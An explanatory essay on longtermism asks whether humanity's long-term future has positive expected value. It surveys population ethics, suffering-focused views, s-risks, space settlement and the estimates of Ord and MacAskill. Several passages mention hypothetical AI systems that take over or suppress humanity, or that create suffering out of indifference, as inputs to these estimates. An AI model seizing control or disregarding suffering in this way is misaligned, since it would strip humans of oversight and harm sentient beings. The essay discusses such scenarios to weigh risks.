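# Is the future good in expectation? The sign of the long-term future

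## What it means to ask whether the future is good in expectation

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Calls to think ahead about climate change or poverty usually concern the next few decades, or at most a century. But longtermists take seriously the possibility that effects thousands or millions of years away should determine what people do now (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025).

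The view is persuasive largely because so many people may yet live. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, estimate the number of future people as one would value a lottery ticket. A 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century, then the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today.

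Many longtermists conclude that preventing human extinction is enormously important. This conclusion also depends on the premise that the future contains more good than bad when averaged over the ways it could go. If the average is bad, a larger future is worse. The dispute over this premise is about the sign of the future's expected value, meaning whether it is positive or negative.

### The exact question

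Suppose that an action prevents extinction with probability p. Its value for the long term is

p × (expected value of the future if humanity survives − expected value of the future if humanity goes extinct).

Preventing extinction does good if the difference in brackets is positive and harm if it is negative. The deaths of people now alive count against extinction on almost any moral view, but on the estimates above they are a very small part of the total.

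*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) compares possible worlds that share the actual past and differ only in whether humans die out by some chosen date. The question is how well things can be expected to go after that date if humans survive until then, for every being whose interests matter morally and not only for humans. Whether human history as a whole has been worth it is a separate question. "Humanity" should also be read broadly, since the far future might include minds that descend from ours and run on computers.

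A future without humans might have a value other than zero, for several reasons. Other animals would probably outlive us in many cases. Mogensen points out that an engineered pandemic is unlikely to kill distantly related species, because genetic distance hinders the spread of pathogens between them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, describe scenarios in which an AI system takes over, eliminates or permanently suppresses humanity, and settles the stars with a vast workforce of other AIs. If those AIs have moral status, how their lives go matters a great deal. Other civilisations might also occupy the space that ours would have filled.

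Subtracting the value of the future without humans can change whether preventing extinction does good. If the future with humans is worth −1 and the future without them is worth −4, preventing extinction does good, because the difference is +3. If the values are +3 and +5, preventing extinction does harm, even though the future with humans is good.

### A worked example

The following example uses illustrative numbers. In it, a future without humans has a value of zero, and there are only three possible futures in which humanity survives.

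| Future if humanity survives | Probability | Value | Contribution | Contribution if suffering counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | +10 | +5 | +5 |
| Neutral | 48% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrible | 2% | −100 | −2 | −6 |
| Expected value | | | +3 | −1 |

For simplicity, assume the good future contains no suffering and the terrible one contains only suffering. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally gets an expected value of +3 and has reason to prevent extinction. Someone who accepts every probability in the table but counts suffering three times as much gets −1. Their disagreement is moral, so no forecast will settle it. The expected value becomes negative once suffering counts for more than 2.5 times as much as happiness.

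A factual disagreement can produce the same result. Suppose a third person weighs suffering and happiness equally but puts the chance of the terrible future at 6%, moving the extra four percentage points from the neutral future. The expected value is again −1. Evidence that terrible futures are rarer than this person thinks would change the answer, whereas for the person who gives suffering triple weight, the chance of the terrible future would have to fall below about 1.7%.

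The value of −100 combines a factual estimate of how many beings would suffer, and how intensely, with a moral judgment about how much happiness would make up for that suffering. People who disagree only about that judgment may put different numbers in that row.

### The moral views, and a second way to change the future

Most arguments for preventing extinction start from the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it. A hundred people at a wellbeing of 10 are as good as fifty people at 20. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* explains that, on this view, we can improve the world either by raising the quality of existing lives or by adding more lives with positive wellbeing. Extinction rules out all the lives that might have been added, which is why it looks so bad to those who hold the view. But the total view does not by itself imply that the future is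 good. If the average life falls below the neutral point, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, each additional life of that kind makes the total worse.

On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering has more weight than creating happiness. The extra weight may be a fixed multiple, like the factor of three in the example. In stronger versions it has no limit, so no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering. On these versions, the happiness in a good future doesn't affect the calculation, and the question becomes whether survival or extinction leads to less suffering. The answer depends heavily on what would happen to animals and other minds in a world without us.

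Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley grant that the case for reducing extinction risk "hangs on our moral view". If bad lives weigh more than good ones, or if future lives will be bad overall, extinction could be the lesser evil. They reply that people who think so should still be longtermists, because humanity can settle into lasting conditions other than extinction, and some of those are much better than others.

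A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is if civilisation survives. Ord's chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between the old curve and the new one is the value of changing its course. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves it for improvements that do not come from preventing an existential catastrophe, which would exclude preventing a permanent dystopia. The broader usage suits the question of sign better because it separates changes in whether humanity survives from changes in what survival is like.

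In the worked example, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is worth +0.03 to the person who weighs suffering and happiness equally, and −0.01 to the person who gives suffering triple weight. Suppose instead that humanity survives, and that someone can move one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the neutral one. That is worth +1 to the first person and +3 to the second, so both favor it even though they disagree about lowering extinction risk. This shows why the sign matters more for extinction than for trajectory changes, though it doesn't show which change is easier to bring about. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a related argument that existential risk should not be treated as the only priority, because many other interventions can substantially influence the long-term future.

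### The assumption in the early arguments

Several influential arguments inferred the future's value from its size and said little about whether that value would be positive or negative. The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) collects the key passages. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. He considered his estimate conservative because it left out space settlement and digital minds, but he was using the number of future lives as a measure of how much good there would be.

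Beckstead (2013) used years of civilisation in a similar way in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. With an expected future of ten billion years, lowering a risk by one in a million gains 10,000 expected years. In the second step of his outline argument, he concludes that the future's expected value is "astronomically great" directly from the premise that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. He does include a condition in one section heading, where he asks how valuable the far future is "assuming it goes well".

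The omission matters most for their conclusions about the value of preventing extinction, which depends on the assumption. It matters less for some of their other conclusions. Bostrom defined existential risk to include the permanent loss of the potential for desirable development, so work to prevent a lasting dystopia also counts as reducing existential risk. Beckstead's main thesis is that the general trajectory of our descendants matters most, and someone could accept that while thinking the default trajectory is bad.

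Greaves and MacAskill explicitly assume that people on average have "lives of significantly positive welfare" and combine this with the total view. If 100 trillion lives lie ahead, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then equivalent to saving a million lives. On their main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future beings, it is equivalent to saving ten quadrillion. If average welfare were instead just as far below the neutral point, the same cut in extinction risk would do an equally large amount of harm.

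Derek Parfit, whose work shaped much of modern population ethics, asked in a few pages at the end of *On What Matters* (2011) whether the good in future history would outweigh the suffering. Mogensen calls the discussion "brief and inconclusive", though it leans towards yes. Parfit wrote that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", and Mogensen comments that "might" falls far short of "will". The expected value of the future depends on what people will probably achieve rather than on what they could achieve. MacAskill later argued for a positive answer at greater length. At the other extreme, the philosopher David Benatar holds that human lives are not worth starting and that it would be better if there were no more people.

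One might instead conclude that nobody can know. *Axiological Cluelessness* grants that rising life expectancy and widening moral concern give some reason for optimism, but points to the poor record of long-range forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, while the arguments above concern periods of up to ten billion years. On this reasoning, someone with no information about the far future should spread probability symmetrically around zero value. The expected value of the far future is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth roughly the lives of the people the catastrophe would kill.

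For the future to have an expected value of zero, good and bad outcomes must be equally likely and equal in size, and the second condition is itself a substantial claim about the future. Even a slight reason to expect one side to be likelier or larger moves the expected value away from zero, and an astronomical population multiplies the difference.

### Whether there is an expected value at all

All of this supposes that the future has an expected value, however hard to estimate. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that it may not have one. He starts from three common assumptions: that a life matters equally whenever it occurs, that the values of lives add up, and that the better of two risky options is the one with the higher expected value.

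A coin-tossing gamble called the Pasadena game shows how an expected value can fail to exist. Someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the payoff is 2<sup>n</sup>/n, a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the terms of the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. The sum approaches about 0.69 if the terms are added in this order, but it can approach any number if they are rearranged. Nothing about the gamble makes one order the right one, so it has no expected value. Any larger gamble that includes some chance of playing the Pasadena game also has no expected value.

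Wilkinson's reason for thinking that the real future is similar comes from cosmology. Civilisation might spread into many clusters, which the expansion of the universe would eventually carry so far apart that no disaster could pass between them. He supposes that each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, and that the average year of a cluster's existence is equally likely to be good or bad. The total value of the future then has roughly the probability density

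p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. He calls this the Aquila game. Every outcome in it is finite, but the probability of huge values falls off slowly. If one adds up the good outcomes as far as some value n, their contribution grows roughly with the square root of n and never levels off. The bad outcomes behave in the same way, and one infinite sum minus another has no definite answer. Under the third assumption alone, no action would then be better than any other, and saving a child's life would be no better than doing nothing.

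Civilisation may not be able to keep growing in this way, or some disasters could strike every cluster at once. Wilkinson answers that if the model has any chance of being right, the expected value of the whole prospect is undefined. He accepts that even odds between good and bad are unrealistic, because he thinks future people are more likely to try to make their descendants happy than miserable, and will succeed more often than chance. That tilts the distribution towards good outcomes, but its expected value is still undefined.

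His repair, which he calls Invariant Value Theory, is to add up the outcomes in a fixed way. Line them up from worst to best, cut off the worst and the best slices, each with the same small probability ε, and calculate the contribution of what remains. Then let ε shrink towards zero:

IV = lim<sub>ε→0</sub> ∫<sub>ε</sub><sup>1−ε</sup> v(P) dP,

where v(P) is the value found a fraction P of the way along the line. To compare two actions, one takes the difference between their values at each point of the line before adding up. An earlier proposal, Relative Expectation Theory, makes the same comparison without the cuts. It gives the right answer about saving a child, but no answer when an action changes the probability of extinction.

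With the repair, the sign of the future matters as much as before. Preventing extinction is an improvement if the distribution tilts towards good, makes things worse if it tilts towards bad, and is neutral if good and bad are perfectly balanced. In the working paper that preceded the article, Wilkinson (2022) put this more starkly, arguing that reducing extinction risk is either infinitely better or infinitely worse than leaving it alone, depending on the tilt. Even a tiny reduction outweighs any finite benefit or harm to people alive today. Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt one of the starting assumptions.

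The repair has other problems. It violates Independence, a widely accepted principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Cutting equal slices from both ends may also look arbitrary. Wilkinson replies that this is the only way of adding up that always gives a symmetric gamble a value equal to its midpoint.

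Another way to get a definite expected value is to give extreme outcomes less and less weight as they grow. The verdict on extinction then depends on how quickly that weight declines, which is another moral choice. Wilkinson thinks his repair makes this discounting unnecessary for the model he describes. He leaves open whether the repair would also fail in more complicated models of the future, and says the argument for discounting extremes might then return.

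## The first detailed estimate and the suffering-focused reply, to 2021

The worked example assumed a 2% chance of a terrible future. Several writers who prioritize preventing suffering have tried to describe what such a future might contain and how likely it is. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, lists ways settling space could multiply suffering even if humans keep control. People might spread wild animals to other planets. Scientists might simulate the evolution of life, or whole wars, in enough detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. Some learning algorithms inside larger computer systems might resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer. Tomasik also expects sources of suffering that nobody has yet imagined.

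Space travel could also relieve suffering, if travellers found animals on other planets and helped them. The philosopher David Pearce calls such efforts "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik doubts that they would make up for the harm. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds than biology ever produced. Unless suffering were extremely rare among those minds, total suffering would rise. Tomasik sees about a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. That estimate leaves out happiness, so someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could accept it and still think the future good.

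David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) made the general case for working on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that focuses mainly on s-risks. An s-risk need not threaten civilisation's survival or success. In one of the paper's examples, an event creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. The happy beings outnumber the unhappy ones by ten billion to one, but there are still more than a thousand trillion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive today.

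Althaus and Gloor focus particularly on AI systems that are indifferent to suffering. Such a system might build sentient worker robots or simulate Earth's past, and it would accept any amount of suffering for a slight gain towards its goal. In a conflict, one side might also try to extort concessions from a more compassionate opponent by threatening to create suffering. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni calls unintended harms "incidental" and deliberate ones "agential", and adds a third category for harms from natural processes in which no agent intervenes.

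None of these scenarios has to be likely for the argument to work. If there were ten independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Large scale can also offset low probability. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife adds as much expected suffering as filling one such planet for certain.

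The routes are not really independent, though, because most require large-scale space settlement and several require that computer programs can be conscious. If one scenario is impossible, others probably are too. Althaus and Gloor admit that indifferent processes might also create happy minds by accident, but they think far fewer arrangements of matter are valuable than bad, and that anyone who gives suffering some extra weight should expect the harm to outweigh the good.

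Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery over all possible futures. The tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than one's exchange rate, the amount of happiness one thinks it takes to make up for a unit of suffering. In the worked example, the ratio was 2.5 to 1. Althaus and Gloor think the true ratio is above one and "plausibly quite a bit larger", though Center on Long-Term Risk researchers might have been expected to put it below one. They object to the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had suggested to them privately. They think most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that go extremely well.

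### Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate

In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to reach an overall verdict in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They assume the total view for most of the argument, and they concentrate on futures with space settlement because those contain nearly all the expected beings.

They first imagine that today's humans and animals spread through space in roughly their present condition. Most people report being fairly content. Most farmed animals probably have bad lives, though factory farming may well end. Wild animals are the hardest case. There are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders for each human, and many small animals die painfully soon after birth.

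The result depends on how much each animal counts. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz weight beings by their number of neurons, happy humans dominate and the expected value is positive, but it turns negative when they use the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals then dominate. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. Nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth, if either is. Other uncertain inputs, such as the future number of insects per human, could also reverse the sign, and the model leaves out digital minds.

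Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore put more weight on what future agents will want. They compare those agents' preferences with the ones we would have after ideal reflection. Future agents might share our values or care about things to which we are indifferent. They are much less likely to value exactly what we think bad, because very few of the many possible sets of preferences are the exact opposite of ours. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, for example, would have no particular aim of preventing flourishing lives. MacAskill later based much of his optimism on a similar asymmetry in people's intentions.

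Indifference can still do enormous harm. People built factory farms to get cheap meat, and very few wanted animals to suffer. Future agents might likewise create sentient "tools", such as conscious robots, that greatly outnumber them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that minds designed for happiness would produce far more welfare per unit of resources than tools designed for work. If even a modest share of future agents cared about welfare, the happiness they deliberately created could exceed the accidental suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settlement is good on most views on which welfare matters, though not on an overwhelming majority. Their conclusion depends on a guess about how much future agents will devote to altruism, and on treating extreme happiness as roughly as important as extreme suffering.

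### Why option value is small

According to the argument from option value, we can leave this question to later generations, who may know more than we do. If humanity survives, wiser people can decide whether to settle space, whereas extinction would permanently remove that choice.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the argument is weak, because the people who would refuse for moral reasons to settle space would probably have settled it fairly well. They illustrate this with invented values for space settlement, assuming that all four combinations are equally likely.

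| Correct moral view | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness matters too | −5 | +100 |

The average is −3.75. If good agents can decline to settle space when settling it would be bad, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25. The −100 stays, because indifferent agents would settle space anyway. In a separate model, where the 90% confidence interval for the future's value ran from −0.9 to 0.9, option value added 0.07.

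Declining to settle space is also demanding, because future people would need good values and accurate predictions, and would have to stop every group that wanted to go. Tomasik is even more doubtful. He expects that if people discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly.

### Who might settle space instead

If humans die out, others might settle in their place. Another species could develop advanced technology in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth has left, or extraterrestrials could arrive. Let H be the value of human settlement, N the value of settlement by others, and p the chance that others settle if humans die out. A future without humans is then worth p × N, and human survival is better only if H is greater than p × N.

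Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other settlers to share fewer of our considered values, so someone who thinks H is negative should usually think N is worse. That makes preventing extinction look better to pessimists. Optimists have less reason to change their minds, because other settlers might do harm or just less good.

Tomasik considers a case where human settlement has a value H of −0.5 and alien settlement has a value of −1. Preventing extinction then reduces expected suffering if p, the probability that aliens would settle space in our absence, is above 50%. But compassionate humans might lose control of the future. If there is an even chance of this, with a result as bad as alien settlement, H falls to −0.75 and p has to exceed 75%. He thinks such a high probability is hard to defend given how little anyone knows about alien life.

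In 2021, DiGiovanni published a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz from a suffering-focused position. He stated that human settlement of space reduces expected suffering only if settlement by others would be more than 1/p times as bad, where p is the probability that others would settle if humans did not. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess 30% for p, so settlement by others would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. The ratio would have to be even higher because later arrivals would reach less of the universe. There is little evidence on whether settlement by others would be that much worse, since we have only one technological species to study.

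AI is a special case, because a system that wiped out humanity would probably settle space itself, making p close to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that settlement guided by human values would be better on nearly all moral views. Tomasik is less sure. A paperclip-maximising AI might still experiment on sentient creatures and run a large sentient workforce, but some AIs with strange goals might cause less suffering than humans would. DiGiovanni tentatively thinks that uncontrolled AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. The case for preventing extinction by AI therefore depends on how human and machine settlers compare, and general pessimism about space settlement can't decide it.

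### Relieving existing suffering, and side effects

The universe may already contain suffering that future people could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a rough calculation for someone who cares only about suffering. They assume a 20% chance that beings who matter already exist elsewhere in the universe, and that if they do, a quarter of altruistic resources would go to helping them. They also assume that future agents devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to malicious ones. About 5% of all resources would then go to relieving suffering and 2.5% to creating it.

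DiGiovanni accepts every step except the ratio of 40 to 1. He thinks 10 to 1 is the most one can defend, since many people would sincerely try to help by creating more life, and so more suffering. At that ratio, 4.5% of resources relieve suffering and 10% create it. The result changes sign at about 21 to 1, and nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the actual ratio will be higher or lower than that.

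Work to prevent extinction also affects worlds in which humanity would have survived anyway. A pandemic or nuclear war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild with crueler values or race carelessly to develop dangerous technology. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing such catastrophes adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. International cooperation against these threats should also make later conflicts less likely. Because of these side effects, they consider work on risks other than AI positive on most views, and roughly neutral even on the most sceptical view they can construct.

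Suffering-focused readers will probably find this part of their case easiest to accept. DiGiovanni agrees that cooperation is valuable, but points out that someone who mainly wants more of it should promote it directly. A benefit that comes from cooperation does not show that reducing extinction risk is the best thing to work on.

### Whether happiness can make up for suffering

DiGiovanni's deeper objection is to the total view. He appeals to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius formulated. In one world, a billion people have wonderful lives, each at a wellbeing of +100, for a total of 100 billion. In a second world, ten billion people live in torment at −100 and 1.2 trillion have lives barely worth living at +1, for a total of 200 billion. The total view therefore ranks the second world higher.

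Even if suffering gets three times as much weight, the second world comes out ahead again once it has about 3.1 trillion people at +1. DiGiovanni proposes the Perfection Dominance Principle to exclude such results. Under this principle, a world where every life is as good as one likes and nobody suffers is no worse than any world containing arbitrarily many beings who experience nothing but extreme suffering, whoever else lives there. To satisfy the principle, he favors the stronger suffering-focused views, on which a future with far more happiness than misery could still be bad.

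A common reply is that people cannot picture a trillion lives, so they fail to feel how much happiness the second world contains, a bias psychologists call scope neglect. DiGiovanni answers that other biases work in the opposite direction. Evolution favors creatures that think life is worth its pains, and people often mistake the relief of suffering for a separate good. He concedes that humans may underrate how happy future minds could be. These explanations give reason to distrust both sets of intuitions, but scope neglect does not fully answer his case, because nobody can picture the billions of tormented people either.

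Views that put no limit on the weight of suffering have serious drawbacks. They imply that a mediocre world without extreme suffering is better than a near-utopia with an arbitrarily small chance of one such experience. DiGiovanni replies that the total view has a similar problem with tiny probabilities, since it implies that near-certain agony is worth accepting for a minute chance of sufficiently great happiness. Arrhenius also proved that five principles, each very hard to deny, cannot all be true, so every theory of population ethics must reject at least one of them.

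Another of DiGiovanni's arguments does not require giving suffering extra weight. Many longtermists think a really good life needs things like freedom, knowledge and relationships as well as pleasure. If so, a world of mindless pleasure would be only slightly good, while intense pain alone could make a world terrible, and most futures that fall short of the ideal could be bad. The argument has little force for people who think only pleasure makes life good. It also leaves open whether a few excellent futures could outweigh the many poor ones, which was the basis of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's optimism.

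In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives the strongest suffering-focused conclusion from premises that many people accept. One premise is that some number of lives of torture is worse than any number of lives just short of being worth living. The other is that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any group of good lives. He also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "better than" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

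It follows that even a single life of torture is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If one were at least as good as k slightly bad lives, then m of them would be at least as good as mk slightly bad lives, which the first premise rules out for some m. Now let G be any group of good lives and choose n large enough for the second premise to apply. Writing ≻ for "is better than",

adding nobody ≻ adding G and n slightly bad lives ≻ adding G and one life of torture.

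So no number of happy people, however happy, could make up for one life of torture.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion and discusses several ways to avoid it. Dropping the assumption that all populations are comparable helps very little, because the conclusion then applies to some fixed number of tortured lives. That number might be ten billion, which is one in a billion billion of the 10<sup>28</sup> future people expected on one estimate. One could instead accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony, or hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. On this last view, the best human lives might also outweigh any number of broiler chickens' lives, if those lives are only just below the neutral point.

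Some philosophers defend the conclusion by appealing to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave the city because they see that the citizens are using the child. When he imagines a child who suffers far away, and whose rescue would destroy the city, he no longer feels that the city's joy is too little to justify letting the suffering continue.

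A weaker view holds that creating bad lives makes the world worse while creating good lives makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen showed in 2023 that this view need not favor extinction, although philosophers often assume it does because some future lives are bound to be bad. For example, if a world contains one person at wellbeing 5, adding two people at 1 each does not make it worse on this view. Changing the two added people's levels to −1 and 5 then plausibly makes the world better, so the final world is not worse than the first, even though it contains a bad life. The same reasoning makes it hard to argue that survival is better.

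Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, applies the ethics of risk to the problem. A driver may be justified in slightly endangering pedestrians by speeding to get an injured person to hospital, but not by speeding to heighten someone's pleasure. He argues that space settlement resembles the second case, because it exposes some future beings to extreme suffering so that others can have happy lives. He concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that do not raise the risk of severe large-scale suffering, such as preventing wars. The principle also seems to count against having children, who cannot consent to the risks of being born, and many people will think that goes too far.

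### Why doubt about the sign does not justify seeking extinction

DiGiovanni thinks people may reasonably work on something other than preventing extinction, but he strongly opposes trying to make extinction more likely. An attempt could easily fail to kill everyone and leave a damaged, violent world whose survivors cared less about others and had technology that might later spread suffering through space. The attempt would also discredit the cause of reducing suffering. Tomasik points out, for example, that opponents still use the Unabomber's violence to smear critics of technology.

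Moral uncertainty supports the same conclusion. Common sense and most theories of moral duty condemn deliberately raising the risk of human extinction, however the future would have turned out. Someone with suffering-focused views should also allow for being wrong about the facts. Tomasik himself gives a 30% chance that settling space would prevent at least as much suffering as it causes.

Tomasik gives a further reason to cooperate with people who want humanity to spread. He expects that somebody will keep developing the necessary technology, and that whoever does will eventually hold most of the world's power. Opposing them has a tiny chance of succeeding completely, while a compromise has a much better chance of preventing a good part of the suffering. For example, supporters of settlement might agree not to spread wildlife or run simulations that contain suffering. In the near term, he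 suggests, the two sides could stop spending money to counteract each other and put it into a project they both support.

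## The case for a positive future in Ord and MacAskill, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill made the case to general readers for protecting humanity's future. They had both helped found effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Both are optimists. Ord focuses on how good the future could become, while MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* to whether it will be good.

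### Ord's picture of humanity's potential

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), he described that potential as the set of all futures that people's choices could still bring about. Its value is that of the best futures people could realistically reach. Extinction shrinks the set to a single future, the one that would happen without us. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes two other ways to lose our potential. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or survive in an "unrecoverable dystopia" with little or no value. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that one such dystopia would be a "world in chains" under totalitarian rule.

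Measuring humanity's potential by the best futures it could reach doesn't show whether the future's expected value is positive or negative. In the worked example, the person who gives suffering triple weight values the good future at +10 but calculates an expected value of −1. Someone can therefore agree with Ord that humanity's potential is enormous and still think that survival has negative expected value.

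Like Bostrom, Ord counts permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so pessimists can support part of his program. But the category covers outcomes of very different value. Suppose there is a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe, and any catastrophe would be a dystopia worth −100. If any catastrophe would instead be extinction, worth 0, existential risk would still be one in six, but the expected value of the future would be almost 17 higher.

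Ord estimates a one in six risk of existential catastrophe this century, which includes outcomes other than extinction. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that AI accounts for about ten percentage points of that risk. He sees a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

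The New York Review of Books quotes Ord's admission that as a younger man he "sometimes took comfort" in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all, since people who never exist cannot suffer. He later answered the worry about a bad future largely by pointing to history. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would not be very concerned about existential risk if every trend pointed to a dreary future with hardly any value, but he thinks the trends point the other way. Lifespans have more than doubled in 200 years, and people in the poorest countries now live longer than people in the richest countries did then. Most people can read, most have escaped extreme poverty, and slavery is much rarer.

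He also treats today's best lives as a lower limit on how good lives could become. He would give up hundreds or perhaps thousands of typical moments for more of his best ones, and he sees no fundamental reason why people could not spend far more of their lives in moments that good.

These trends describe humans, and over the same period people built factory farms. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, objects in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) that past progress has mostly benefited a narrow range of the beings who may exist in the future. Ord has another answer that depends less on the trends. He says people do not need to know yet which futures are best, as long as they avoid the ones that are clearly among the worst and leave the rest to a later period of reflection. This is a form of the argument from option value, and it works only if the people who inherit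 the decision make it well.

### Whether human lives are good today

MacAskill starts with the present. In most wellbeing surveys, people rate how satisfied they are, which does not show whether their lives are worth living. In the best-known survey, people place themselves on an imaginary ladder that runs from step 0, the worst possible life for them, to step 10, the best. To work out how many people have bad lives, we also need to know which step is the neutral point, below which a life is bad.

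In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill combines a British study of the neutral point with worldwide answers to the ladder question. About 5% of people place themselves at step 0 or 1, and another 5% at step 2. If the study is right, between 5% and 10% of the world's population have lives below neutral.

He calls this "a big if". The study had only 70 participants, and interviews with ten people in its second part showed that some had misunderstood the question. About half of the respondents gave answers implying that no life, or at least no step on the ladder, falls below neutral, while a significant minority gave answers implying that life at step 0 is infinitely bad. It is hard to see how a single neutral point could represent both groups. People also tend to judge themselves against those around them, so the same step may represent very different lives in different countries.

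Surveys of daily emotions give a more positive picture. In one, 74% of respondents reported more positive than negative feelings from the day before, and 18% reported more negative ones. MacAskill gives this result little weight. The survey had two questions about positive feelings, such as whether people had smiled or laughed, and four about negative ones, such as depression. It didn't measure how strong the feelings were, so someone who laughed once and felt depressed all day could still be counted as having had more positive feelings than negative ones.

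Another method is to ask people which experiences they would skip if they could. Researchers including the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth asked people this at moments during their day, and in a smaller study people reviewed a day afterwards. If someone would skip an hour, they would presumably rather not have had it.

MacAskill considers whether the answers might show only impatience. Someone might want to skip a pleasant drive to a theme park because the park will be even better, although skipping the drive would mean losing a pleasant hour of life. He doubts this explanation because people wanted to skip about as much when they looked back, when they had nothing to be impatient for. He adds that happier people skipped less, but this is weaker evidence because unhappy people may also be more impatient.

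He also draws on surveys in the United States and India that asked people to compare the happiness and suffering in their lives. These surveys avoid the problem of finding a neutral step on a ladder, but they depend on people's memories and on how each person weighs happiness against suffering.

Economic growth should improve these figures if people become more satisfied as they grow richer. MacAskill sides with economists who find that they do, but the evidence is mixed. Anthis points out that reported happiness in the United States has changed little since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. MacAskill himself cites a study in which Himba herders living a traditional, seminomadic life were more satisfied than a matched group of British people.

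### Whether good lives can make up for terrible ones

At best, these surveys show how people weigh good and bad within their own lives. Magnus Vinding, who wrote a book defending suffering-focused ethics, objects that MacAskill never shows that the good in some lives can outweigh extreme suffering in others. A person who would accept a dull commute for a pleasant evening has not agreed that strangers may be tortured so that others can be happy.

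MacAskill argues by symmetry that creating happy lives is good. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he imagined creating someone who would live for ten years in extreme suffering. Almost everyone agrees that this would be wrong because of what the life would be like. He asked why creating a life in which every day is as good as one's best day would not be good for the same kind of reason.

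Vinding replies that suffering is a problem for whoever experiences it, but a lack of happiness is not a problem if nobody exists to miss it. Even if creating happy people is good, it does not follow that creating enough of them could make up for lives of torture, as the Very Repugnant Conclusion requires. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, makes the related complaint that MacAskill defends the total view in about four pages and tells general readers that his premises are not particularly controversial, although philosophers disagree fiercely about that view.

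Both sides have some support in public opinion. MacAskill cites a study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. Vinding points to other results from the same research, in which participants thought, on average, that a population needed at least three happy people for every unhappy one before it was better for it to exist than not. In a pilot study, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a new world that would include ten people who generally suffer. The median participant required 100 happy people for each suffering one.

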